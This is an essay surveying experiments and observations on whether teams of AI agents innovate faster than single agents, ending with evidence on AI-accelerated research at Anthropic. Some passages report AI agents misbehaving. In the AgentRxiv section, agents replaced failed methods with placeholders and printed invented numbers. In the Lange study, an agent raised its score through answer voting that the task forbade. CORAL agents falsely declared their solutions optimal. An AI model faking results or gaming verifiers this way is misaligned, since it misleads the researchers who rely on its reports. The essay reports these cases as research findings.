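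Most of the AI teams' lead over humans did not depend on teamwork. Single AI agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, which gave them between two-thirds and four-fifths of the best teams' lead. The best type of team beat the single agent for each of the three models tested, by 0.39 to 0.61 standard deviations, but choosing the best of several types after seeing the results tends to exaggerate such gains.

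The experiment provides better evidence about contact between agents. GPT-4.1 teams whose members produced and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, lower than a single agent. Teams that discussed their ideas, repeatedly proposing a new one and comparing it with the earlier ones, scored 0.308. The difference remained after Hu and colleagues accounted for how much text each team generated, so more computation alone does not explain it. For o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the same kind of discussion raised the score only from 0.322 to 0.343. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models already do internally some of what a discussion does.

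Teams of six had no advantage over teams of three. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.280 with three members and 0.271 with six, and human teams also scored slightly lower with six, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving the agents different personalities did not raise creativity either.

The human teams were a modest baseline. Hu and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists and a university's volunteer pool, and gave them at most 12 minutes per problem. More than half the participants were students. The result is strong evidence that these models can produce more original proposals than such groups can in a short session, but the study did not compare the models with engineers who have worked on plastic waste for years.

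### Accuracy, creativity and usable innovation

These experiments measure outcomes that can change independently of each other. Accuracy tests use questions with known answers, so even a perfect score adds no innovations. Suppose that each of thirty agents has a 5% chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 79% if their attempts are independent, but only 5% if they all make the same attempt, so redundancy reduces the chance of discovery too. Voting also suits discovery less well than it suits accuracy tests, because a majority vote would usually discard the proof that works, whereas a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs, would pick it out. A team that gains nothing from voting could therefore still be valuable if its members try different things and something can check the results.

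Creativity ratings, by contrast, reward new ideas, but nobody built or tested any of the ideas that Hu and colleagues collected. The judges rated usefulness by reading 100 words, and a proposal that sounds practical can still fail because of its cost or an overlooked detail. If testing is the bottleneck, as it is in Weitzman's model, AI teams could produce many more promising proposals without increasing the number of innovations.

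None of these experiments measures growth over time. Agents start each problem without the solutions other teams have found, but innovation depends on keeping and reusing such solutions.

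## Experiments in which AI agents share their discoveries

When AI agents work on a problem for hours or days, each can use the others' partial results during the search. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* measures the effect of this sharing. Each team consists of k copies of one model working in a shared folder, without a coordinator or assigned roles. Each agent keeps its own conversation and scratch space, and posts findings, failures and scores to a common log. The researchers compared each team with the best of k isolated agents that had the same model, tools and budget per agent.

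The teams also followed rules that protect variety. Each agent had to claim a different approach before starting, could adopt a colleague's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one variation of its own. Isolated agents can't divide up approaches, so the comparison measures the combined effect of sharing and these rules. The fully connected players in Derex and Boyd's remedy game had no such rules, and all ended up on one path.

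### Games, packing and compression

The researchers used three tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In the packing task, they write a program that fits irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. In the compression task, they build a program that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 99.4% accuracy and takes up as few bytes as possible.

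| Task | Agents | Best isolated agent | Team | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | – |
| Games solved | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | – |
| Packing, 3 hours | 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Packing, up to 72 hours (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 4 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Packing, up to 72 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Compression, 96 hours | 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

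The solve rates are low because the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of the games are too hard for it. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily, which would leave no room for communication to help. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once, and two of those games account for almost nine-tenths of their advantage. Isolated agents never solved LP85 in 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it in 13 of 20. Teams solved FT09 in 100% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best of five isolated agents. Teams also got further on average in 18 of the 25 games, and where they did worse, the difference was less than one level.

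Teams and isolated agents had equal budgets of moves, but teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of isolated agents. The extra tokens don't explain the teams' advantage, because it took 33 isolated agents to match a team of five, and they used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. Giving one agent the moves of all five didn't help either. On LP85, such an agent cleared each level in at most 10% of its attempts.

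The packing scores are less certain because each is the best of several runs. In the three-hour test, the researchers ran 60 isolated agents and 20 teams of three, giving both groups the same number of agent-hours, but the best team's score is weak evidence of how a typical team performs. The longer test had only two teams of four for each model. Even with up to 24 times as long, neither model's teams came close to 0.945, which suggests that the three-hour record came from an unusually good run.

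The log of that run still contains an example of how sharing can produce something new. One agent noticed that placing pieces as low as possible left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill, and proposed placing each piece where it touches the most others. Its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece within the time limit, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent improved the method further by also counting contact with the walls of the box. The best isolated agent also tried this method, but didn't get it to work as well within three hours.

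The final digit classifier combined two lines of work. One agent had a design of 1,993 bytes when the team's record was already 1,970. The agent kept working on it, added a component that a colleague had developed, and reached 1,959 bytes. The colleague then saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the stored numbers.

### Why shared progress adds up

The researchers explain these gains with a simple model of a task that requires m improvements, one after another. An isolated agent has to find all of them itself. In a team, whoever finds the next improvement first passes it on, and everyone continues from there. If X_ij is the time that agent i needs for step j, then

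T_isolated = min_i (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

T_team = min_i X_i1 + min_i X_i2 + … + min_i X_im

The team is never slower in this model, because a different agent can be the quickest at each step.

For example, suppose five agents face a task with ten steps, and each step takes a lone agent an hour on average, with the random variation that the model assumes. The team needs two hours on average and is almost certain to finish within five. The chance that at least one of five isolated agents finishes within five hours is about 15%. With 20 steps and a ten-hour limit, the team is still almost certain to finish, but the isolated agents' chance drops below 2%.

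The researchers call this an "exponential separation" because isolated agents become exponentially less likely to succeed as the task gets longer. The term does not mean that innovation grows exponentially. Doubling the number of agents halves the team's average completion time, so the team's speed is proportional to its size (a scaling exponent of 1). Progress is also steady over time, since each step takes the team as long as the one before.

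The model makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that agents keep searching independently after each shared result. If several try the same next step, five agents may be only as effective as two. Effective team size measures this redundancy. The second assumption is that agents can recognise an improvement. All three tasks provide a verifier, such as a cleared level or a measured file size. Without a verifier, agents can't safely build on each other's partial results, so the task effectively has a single step (m = 1), for which the model predicts no advantage.

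To test this, the researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official check runs only at the end. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the tasks. At least one of two isolated agents solved 62.4%, and a single agent solved 52.5%. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the gap between the pairs and the isolated agents is between one and two tasks and the pairs had only two runs. The scoring also favoured the isolated agents, because only one of their two results had to be correct, while each pair submitted a single joint result.

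There is better evidence that sharing helps only when agents have enough computing power. When five agents had to split one agent's moves, they never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than a single agent with the same total number of moves. After half an hour, the compression team's classifier still took up about 75,000 bytes, while isolated agents had got theirs below 15,000. The team needed about an hour to catch up.

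### Laboratories that read each other's papers

In an earlier experiment, *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), AI agents shared finished papers through an archive. The agents worked in automated "laboratories", groups that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. Each laboratory looked for better ways to prompt a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test.

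A laboratory of AI agents wrote 40 papers in sequence and read five of its earlier papers before each new project. Its best method raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When it couldn't read its earlier papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4–73.8% after about ten papers. Building on earlier results therefore added over four percentage points, although the experiment involved only one laboratory.

Three laboratories that shared an archive reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers and spent $280, compared with $92 for a single laboratory. A fairer comparison is with three more laboratories that Schmidgall and Moor ran separately, each reading only its own papers. Those averaged 77.4%, while the three that shared averaged 78.7%. Sharing thus added 1.3 points, or six or seven more problems solved out of 500.

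Sharing also seemed to save time. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But if each of the three wrote seven papers, they wrote about 21 in total, almost as many as the single laboratory, and reached that score sooner mainly because they worked in parallel.

The laboratories also chose their best methods using the same 500 problems that measured their success, so the more methods they tried, the more likely one was to score well by luck. But luck was not the whole explanation, because the single laboratory's best method also worked on other tests. For example, it raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%.

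Some of the papers reported false results. When code failed, the agents sometimes replaced the central part of a method with a placeholder, or had the program print realistic numbers that no experiment had produced. Schmidgall and Moor suspect this happened partly because the system gave higher ratings to papers with better results. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figures. An archive without such checks could spread invented findings as easily as real ones.

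### Divided budgets

Results from 2026 are less favourable to sharing when the whole team gets no more experiments than a single agent. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of nine agents, three that mainly propose experiments and six that run them. The agents share a log of results, a list of failures and a forum where they criticise proposals and regroup when progress stalls. One task was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. The original program scored 0.998.

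| Arrangement | Best score within 50 experiments |
|---|---|
| Nine agents, full sharing | 0.9777 |
| One agent | 0.9790 |
| Shared results, no discussion | 0.9814 |
| Six isolated agents | 0.9833 |

The full team's lead over the single agent is too small to be meaningful. Three separate runs of the full team, each with 62 to 75 experiments, ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795. The single agent reached 0.9773 with 83 experiments. Its score differs from the nearest team result by 0.0004, while the team's results differ from each other by up to 0.0018.

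The isolated agents did clearly worse than either. Each had only about eight experiments, and five of the six began by discovering the same improvement. Duplicates used about a third of their budget. They later found different improvements, but no agent could combine them. Sharing therefore made up for the losses from dividing the work but added little beyond that, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. However, each arrangement except the full team was run only once, and the full team used more language-model computation than the single agent.

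The full team did better than the single agent once the easy improvements were gone. Gao and colleagues started both from a program that already scored 0.9777, where lower is better. The team made seven accepted changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, although one of the seven only remeasured the starting program. The single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments and never proposed the team's first successful change. This suggests that a team keeps finding new directions for longer, but this result also comes from one run of each.

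Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, tested shared memory more directly. Two agents tried to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. They could read each other's conclusions in one condition but not in the other. Sharing sped up progress and helped the weaker agent keep up. The best final score was slightly higher with sharing, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three runs in each condition, the test could have detected only a large difference.

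Lange and colleagues also found a weakness in their verifier. In two of three runs with another model, an agent raised its score by having the trained model answer each question several times and combining the answers by vote, although the original program allowed only one answer. The automatic checks missed this, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the programs by hand. In a team that shares results, such a program would look like a real improvement, and others might build on it.

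### Duplicated work

A shared log doesn't prevent agents from duplicating work. In CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments, two coding agents submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart. They duplicated each other's work again on the next feature, even though one of them had posted a note claiming it. In another CORAL run, which tried to speed up a program for graphics chips, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens. The run continued to a billion tokens while the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they only wrote text.

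*Stateless Language Agents* presents a system that restricts contact between agents instead. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of all results and assigns each of the others a specific experiment. These workers see their own assignment, program and feedback, but not each other's work. Without the Advisor's assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. They also made less progress when the researchers let them see each other's work. In one test, the agents had to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible, and after a full run the final program needed 224 more cycles than it did when the workers were isolated.

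Within the full token budget, the system outperformed CORAL and two other systems on every task, though most of these comparisons had only one run per system. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Coordination can therefore require few tokens, at least when one agent reads everyone's results and the others don't have to.

### The shape of improvement

None of these curves shows lasting acceleration. If the size of the digit classifier had declined exponentially, it would have halved at regular intervals. The team halved it about five times between the first half-hour and hour 20, when the team passed the human record, but achieved only a third of a halving in the remaining 76 hours. Schmidgall and Moor's three laboratories gained 6.0 percentage points in their first seven papers and 3.6 in the remaining 33. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, the first accepted change accounted for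 about half of the total improvement.

As with the paper planes, some of this flattening comes from the tasks, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% and pieces cannot fill more than the whole rectangle. The packing team left less than half as much empty space as the best isolated agent, but its score was only modestly higher (0.945 versus 0.883). Because of these limits, the experiments can't show how innovation would grow in a field where solving one problem opens up new ones.

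Several studies also varied the number of agents:

| Study | Number of agents | Result with more agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* | 1, 3, 5 | Games solved rose from 0.5% to 4.6% and 8.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | 2, 4, 9, 14 | Best number varied by task; 14 was never best |
| Lange and colleagues | 1, 2, 4 | Faster with two; four brought no further gain |
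| *Stateless Language Agents* | 1 to 15 workers | Runs took 6.6 to 7.3 times less time |

In the games, the scaling exponent differs greatly between measures. Between three and five agents, the solve rate rose with an exponent of about 1.1, so it was roughly proportional to team size. The number of isolated agents needed to match the team rose with an exponent of about 1.8. Both exponents depend heavily on one game, LP85. Teams of three solved it at most 25% of the time, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. This difference accounts for at least 47% of the overall rise in the solve rate. The larger teams also used about three times as many tokens in total, so the solve rate rose much more slowly than the computation.

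Gao and colleagues tested a wider range of team sizes, but did not allow larger teams more experiments. On the language-model task, teams of two, four and nine agents all scored about 0.978, while the team of 14 scored 0.9821. On a protein task, where higher is better, the score fell from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14. On a third task, predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in the heart, the team of nine did best. Most team sizes had only one run on each task, so the results show that adding agents can hurt performance, but not how performance varies with team size.

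*Stateless Language Agents* covers the widest range of group sizes. Its runs had a fixed token budget, and 15 workers finished about seven times sooner than one, an exponent of about 0.7 for speed. In one comparison, the larger groups were 337 cycles behind the smallest after a quarter of the budget, but ended within four cycles of it, so more workers reached a similar result sooner. This exponent measures how fast a group spends its budget. Estimating one for innovation itself would require giving each additional agent its own budget, as the game experiment did, and testing a much wider range than one to five agents.

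## Observation of open platforms for AI agents

The experiments on sharing used small teams that researchers set up for a few hours or days. Open platforms are less controlled, since agents choose what to work on and nobody assigns them collaborators. Three platforms from 2026 have detailed public records. Moltbook is a social network with more than a million registered AI agents and no shared task. On EinsteinArena, agents work on open mathematical problems, and on Agora, 13 agents worked on one machine learning problem. Moltbook is by far the largest of the three but has the weakest evidence of innovation.

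### A million agents without a shared task

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit, except that the accounts belong to AI agents, which post, comment and vote. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed its public record up to March. Only 174,458 of the 1.6 million registered agents, about one in nine, had posted or commented.

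In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that posts received 7.7 direct replies on average in the platform's first days, but 93.5% of comments went unanswered, so they rarely led to a conversation. Lu and colleagues write that 93.5% of posts received no reply, but this figure probably refers to comments.

A few very active agents, or hubs, dominate the platform. To measure this, Lu and colleagues treated each thread as a group consisting of the author and everyone who commented within the same hour. They gave each group an equality score, which is 1 if its members are all equally active across the platform and close to 0 if one hub is far more active than the rest. They also measured how unequal activity is overall, on a scale from 0 (everyone is equally active) to 1 (one member does everything), and compared Moltbook with human networks:

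| Network | Overall inequality | Equality within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.863 | 0.413 |
| Company email | 0.727 | – |
| Face-to-face contact at a conference | 0.371 | 0.691 |
| Co-authors of physics papers | 0.285 | 0.552 |
| Reddit | 0.205 | 0.524 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.100 | 0.581 |

(Company email has no equality score because every exchange in the data involved just two people.)

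The equality score depends on how active a group's members are, so equally active agents that ignored each other would score high. Studies that traced replies provide more direct evidence of interaction. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 11.25 million comments, 93.4% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment, and the top 1% of authors received 56.8% of all comments. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads, and that comments shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the post they responded to. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared comment networks on Moltbook and Reddit and found much more mutual exchange on Reddit.

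Mutual replies also became rarer as Moltbook grew. In Holtz's data from the first days, when one agent had replied to another, there was a 20% chance that the other had ever replied back. In the larger dataset of *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, that chance was under 3%. The two studies count replies slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The growth in agents therefore did not give each of them more useful contact.

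Lu and colleagues blame the pattern of contact rather than the ability of the models. They placed 22 language models in groups of fixed shapes and found that the equality score was nearly the same for every model. But the researchers had decided who belonged to each group, so the score could hardly have depended on the model. They also simulated how a new habit spreads. When 5% of agents started with the habit, it reached about 91% of them through contact in pairs but died out in groups of three. When 15% started with it, it reached 97% even in groups of three. This difference follows from the rules of the simulation, in which an agent in a group adopts the habit only if most of the others already have it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the spread of habits, not problem-solving.

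Many of the accounts may not be independent agents. Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1% of active agents as possibly coordinated because they showed at least one of four warning signs, such as posting several times within seconds or repeating nearly identical text. Requiring two signs lowered the share to 37%, and requiring three lowered it to almost nothing. Activity was still very unequal after they removed the flagged accounts.

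People also influence what the agents do. Of the agents with a profile, 35.2% had a verified Twitter/X account, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of a human operator. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators write files that set an agent's opinions, style and topics, though some leave it more freedom than others. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that the public record cannot show how far an agent's posts reflect its own decisions. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about how a million independent AI agents would behave.

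### Planted questions on Moltbook

Agents could still learn from each other by reading posts without replying, which leaves no public trace. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for collective intelligence more directly in *Superminds Test*. Their agents, disguised as ordinary accounts, posted tasks with known answers on Moltbook and waited for others to respond.

| Task | Posts | Posts without a response | Correct responses |
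|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | In 4 of 35 threads |
| Simple arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments |

The exam questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be too hard for current models. Only 35 questions received any comments. At least one comment had the right answer in four of those threads, and the discussion as a whole reached it in three. Working alone on the same 35 questions, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. There was no sign of a group doing better than its best member, although differences of one to three questions could be due to chance.

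Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one did the same. The gains are hard to distinguish from noise. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from 8.6% to 14.3% with these comments, but it had also scored 14.3% without them in the earlier comparison.

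The arithmetic task is more informative, because no agent could solve it without using what others had written. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and comments from other planted accounts gave the number of games per year and the points per game. Twelve comments attempted such a problem, and 11 were correct. Agents could therefore combine information from several accounts, but rarely did. However, the agents that responded may have been better at such problems than those that didn't.

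Some of the planted posts may have gone unanswered because of how Moltbook distributes attention. If few agents saw them, the lack of responses is weak evidence about the agents' willingness to cooperate. Li and colleagues found that threads under ordinary posts were just as shallow, but thread depth measures how long discussions last, not how likely a post is to get any response. The agents also had no particular reason to answer, since their operators may not have asked them to solve other accounts' problems.

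### Records in mathematics on EinsteinArena

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform that opened on 19 March 2026. Anyone can send an agent to work on its list of open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public verifier, which agents can download to test their ideas before submitting. The best solutions are also public, so a newcomer can start from the current record. Agents share partial ideas and failed attempts on a discussion board.

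By May, agents had found new best results for 11 of the 15 problems. Many of the improvements are tiny. The score on a problem about how far apart 50 points on a sphere can be rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. The score on another problem, related to prime numbers, rose more, from 0.921 to 0.995. The earlier figure came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, but Bianchi and colleagues note that people already knew of substantially better solutions to this problem.

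The most striking result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, as one can check with coins. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact number, so mathematicians look for arrangements with as many spheres as possible. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve later found an arrangement of 593.

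EinsteinArena required 594 spheres. The verifier added up how much the spheres in a submission overlapped, and an arrangement was valid only if the total was zero. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early submissions, but they remained far from valid. Another agent, Gradient, then found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.156, which CHRONOS and others refined without changing its basic shape. The breakthrough was a new kind of arrangement from alpha_omega_agents, with an overlap of 0.0119. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and a third agent, KawaiiCorgi, kept its structure and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude.

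KawaiiCorgi completed the solution, starting from the public arrangement by alpha_omega_agents. It replaced the official score with a simpler formula that a standard algorithm could minimise efficiently, which reduced the error from about 10^−10 to 10^−50. KawaiiCorgi then noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers. Rounding them to exact values removed the overlap.

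Some of this history is a reconstruction. Bianchi and colleagues describe KawaiiCorgi's starting point, but they inferred the family tree of submissions by comparing 140 numerical features of each one. They linked each submission to the most similar earlier one if the similarity exceeded a cutoff they had chosen by hand. Similar arrangements that two agents found independently could therefore appear as parent and child.

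The step from 594 to 604 came from a follow-up in which Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the result. Using KawaiiCorgi's rounding method, the agents reached 600 fairly easily. An agent then compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 spheres and found that they all shared the same 496 spheres. Keeping those and placing 108 others at positions outside the whole-number pattern gave 604. Open interaction thus added one sphere to the record. The follow-up that the researchers directed added ten, but it relied on a method that an outside agent had made public.

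Bianchi and colleagues also had to increase the verifier's precision to 80 digits after the launch, because the difference between a valid and an invalid arrangement can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect.

In another case, the effects of collaboration and computation are hard to separate. Agents had to find a function that scores as high as possible on a measure of overlap with shifted copies of itself. Earlier AI systems had described the function with 50,000 numbers. One agent doubled this to 100,000, four others refined the result, and one of those four, ClaudeExplorer, then used 400,000 numbers and set the record. The agents built on each other's solutions, but part of the gain came from describing the function in more detail, which a single agent with enough computing power could also have done.

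### Thirteen workers on Agora

Agora, which Zhang, Zou and colleagues developed at NVIDIA (*Agora*, 2026), keeps a more exact record of who built on what. Every contribution lists the earlier ones it extends. Agents can post results, failures, untested ideas and checks of other agents' work. There is no central planner, and each agent reads a summary of the record before choosing its next experiment.

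Zhang and colleagues tested Agora with 13 workers, each an account that coding agents used in successive sessions. The workers had to set the roughly 120 million parameters of a language model without training it, using only what they could extract from 141 other trained models. None of those models had the same dimensions as the target model, so copying their parameters across was not straightforward. The score was in bits per byte, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 3.39, and a normally trained GPT-2 model of similar size scores about 1.0.

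In nearly 12 days, the workers made 1,703 contributions and lowered the score to 1.899, closing 62% of the gap. The best method mainly stores a table of which word fragments tend to follow which, compiled from the predictions of six trained models. Its recorded ancestry contains 145 contributions from 15 accounts, and four-fifths of the links between those contributions connect different accounts. Workers also posted 165 checks of each other's results. None reported a failure, but the record would not show a failed check that nobody posted.

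Almost all of the improvement came early:

| Time since the first scored attempt | Score | New step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | Copies parameters from other models |
| 33 minutes | 2.52 | Uses how common each word fragment is |
| 1.4 hours | 2.13 | Uses which fragment follows which |
| 6.5 hours | 1.932 | Averages predictions over 24 contexts |
| 6 days | 1.903 | Uses a neglected part of the model |
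| 11.5 days | 1.899 | Adds connections between parts of the model |

One account, worker1, posted the first three of these steps, which together produced about 85% of the total improvement over the untrained model's score. The first 18 scored contributions account for about 98% of the improvement, and the remaining 1,106 for 2%. Most of the long ancestry therefore consists of small refinements. It leaves out the four earliest steps in the table because nobody recorded them as parents of the later work.

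The last refinements may be worth even less than they seem. The final record beat the previous one by 0.0000003, but running the same code on different hardware could change the score by about 0.0005. The workers also chose every component using the same 200 texts on which their progress was measured, so some gains might not carry over to other texts.

Sharing did not keep the workers' approaches varied. By the sixth day, more than a third of activity concerned a single group of similar ideas, and progress had stalled. Zhang and colleagues then added summaries that pointed out neglected directions, and told eight of the workers to read them and avoid the most crowded direction. The next day, 86% of these workers' descriptions mentioned the new summaries or suggestions, up from less than 1%. Within hours, one of these workers had found the improvement to 1.903 in a neglected part of the model.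 The researchers can't tell how much of the change came from the summaries and how much from the new instructions. Either way, variety depended partly on human intervention, as it had on rules about claiming different approaches in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*.

### Collaboration and the speed of discovery

Unlike agents on Moltbook, those on EinsteinArena and Agora had a common goal, a verifier and a store of results that they could copy exactly. An agent that downloads a solution can build on it without talking to its author, much as Heylighen described for people who improve a wiki page. Innovation may therefore depend more on a usable record than on conversation.

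The comparison can't show which of these features made the difference, because the platforms differ in all of them. They also differ in the models their agents use, their computing power and what their operators want. Li and colleagues gave Moltbook's agents definite problems and most went unanswered, so posting a problem is not enough. But they didn't provide a public verifier or a reward for solving the problems.

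The successes on EinsteinArena and Agora don't prove that collaboration made discovery faster, because neither platform included a matched comparison. Bianchi and colleagues write that the largest gains came from interaction rather than from a single unusually strong run. Their evidence shows that agents used each other's work, but not how long the same agents would have needed without it. Isolated systems also set records. AlphaEvolve found the arrangement of 593 spheres, and SimpleTES later beat EinsteinArena's result on one of the 11 problems.

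A long ancestry doesn't solve this problem, because when everyone starts from the best available result, nearly every improvement will have ancestors from other agents, however little time the borrowing saved. If Agora's 13 workers had spent the same 12 days in isolation, each would have built on its own results, and the best of them might also have ended near 1.90. Worker1's quick start makes it plausible that an isolated worker could have made most of the improvement, though perhaps not the last 2%.

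Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring Agora's effect on discovery per unit of computing requires a matched comparison. Such comparisons are possible even for open-ended research. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) compared a network of 16 agents with a group of isolated agents that had the same budget to search cancer data. An expert rated the network's best findings as more novel and of higher quality. An open platform could run a similar test by hiding the shared record from a random half of its agents.

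## Observation of laboratories and firms that use AI agents

AI companies now use far more agents in their own research than the experiments on sharing did, and some publish figures on the results. Software firms leave a public record of code, releases and downloads. This evidence can show whether innovation has risen with the amount of work agents do, although it includes no comparison group of isolated agents.

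### Research led by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were running at once. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had forecast similar growth, with the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory rising from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

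People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' mistakes would carry over into the 26%. The share can also rise without any change in the rate of innovation, if Claude takes over tasks that people would have done just as quickly.

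The speed at which models improve is a more direct measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for it. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or if Anthropic expects it to be. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

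Anthropic's estimate of the speedup from AI changed within three months. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the speedup at less than twofold, and a private version gave a central estimate just below two. In September, Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5.

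On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

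### Two measures of AI capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about every four months. The rate has stayed roughly steady even though companies use many more agents in research than they did in 2024.

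The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger when unreleased models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the acceleration include three that finished training between July and October and have not been released. Mowshowitz accepts that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

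The size of the acceleration depends on how one measures it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

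METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't think these factors could explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

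In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company.

If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it may still be exponential. A line twice as steep on the index would mean that the time horizon doubles every two months instead of every four. Growth would be faster than exponential only if the slope kept rising, and one year of data from one company is too little to establish that.

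### The strength of the feedback loop

Whether the slope keeps rising depends partly on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this effect. They rearranged the condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that it depends on three quantities:

r × u × k > 1

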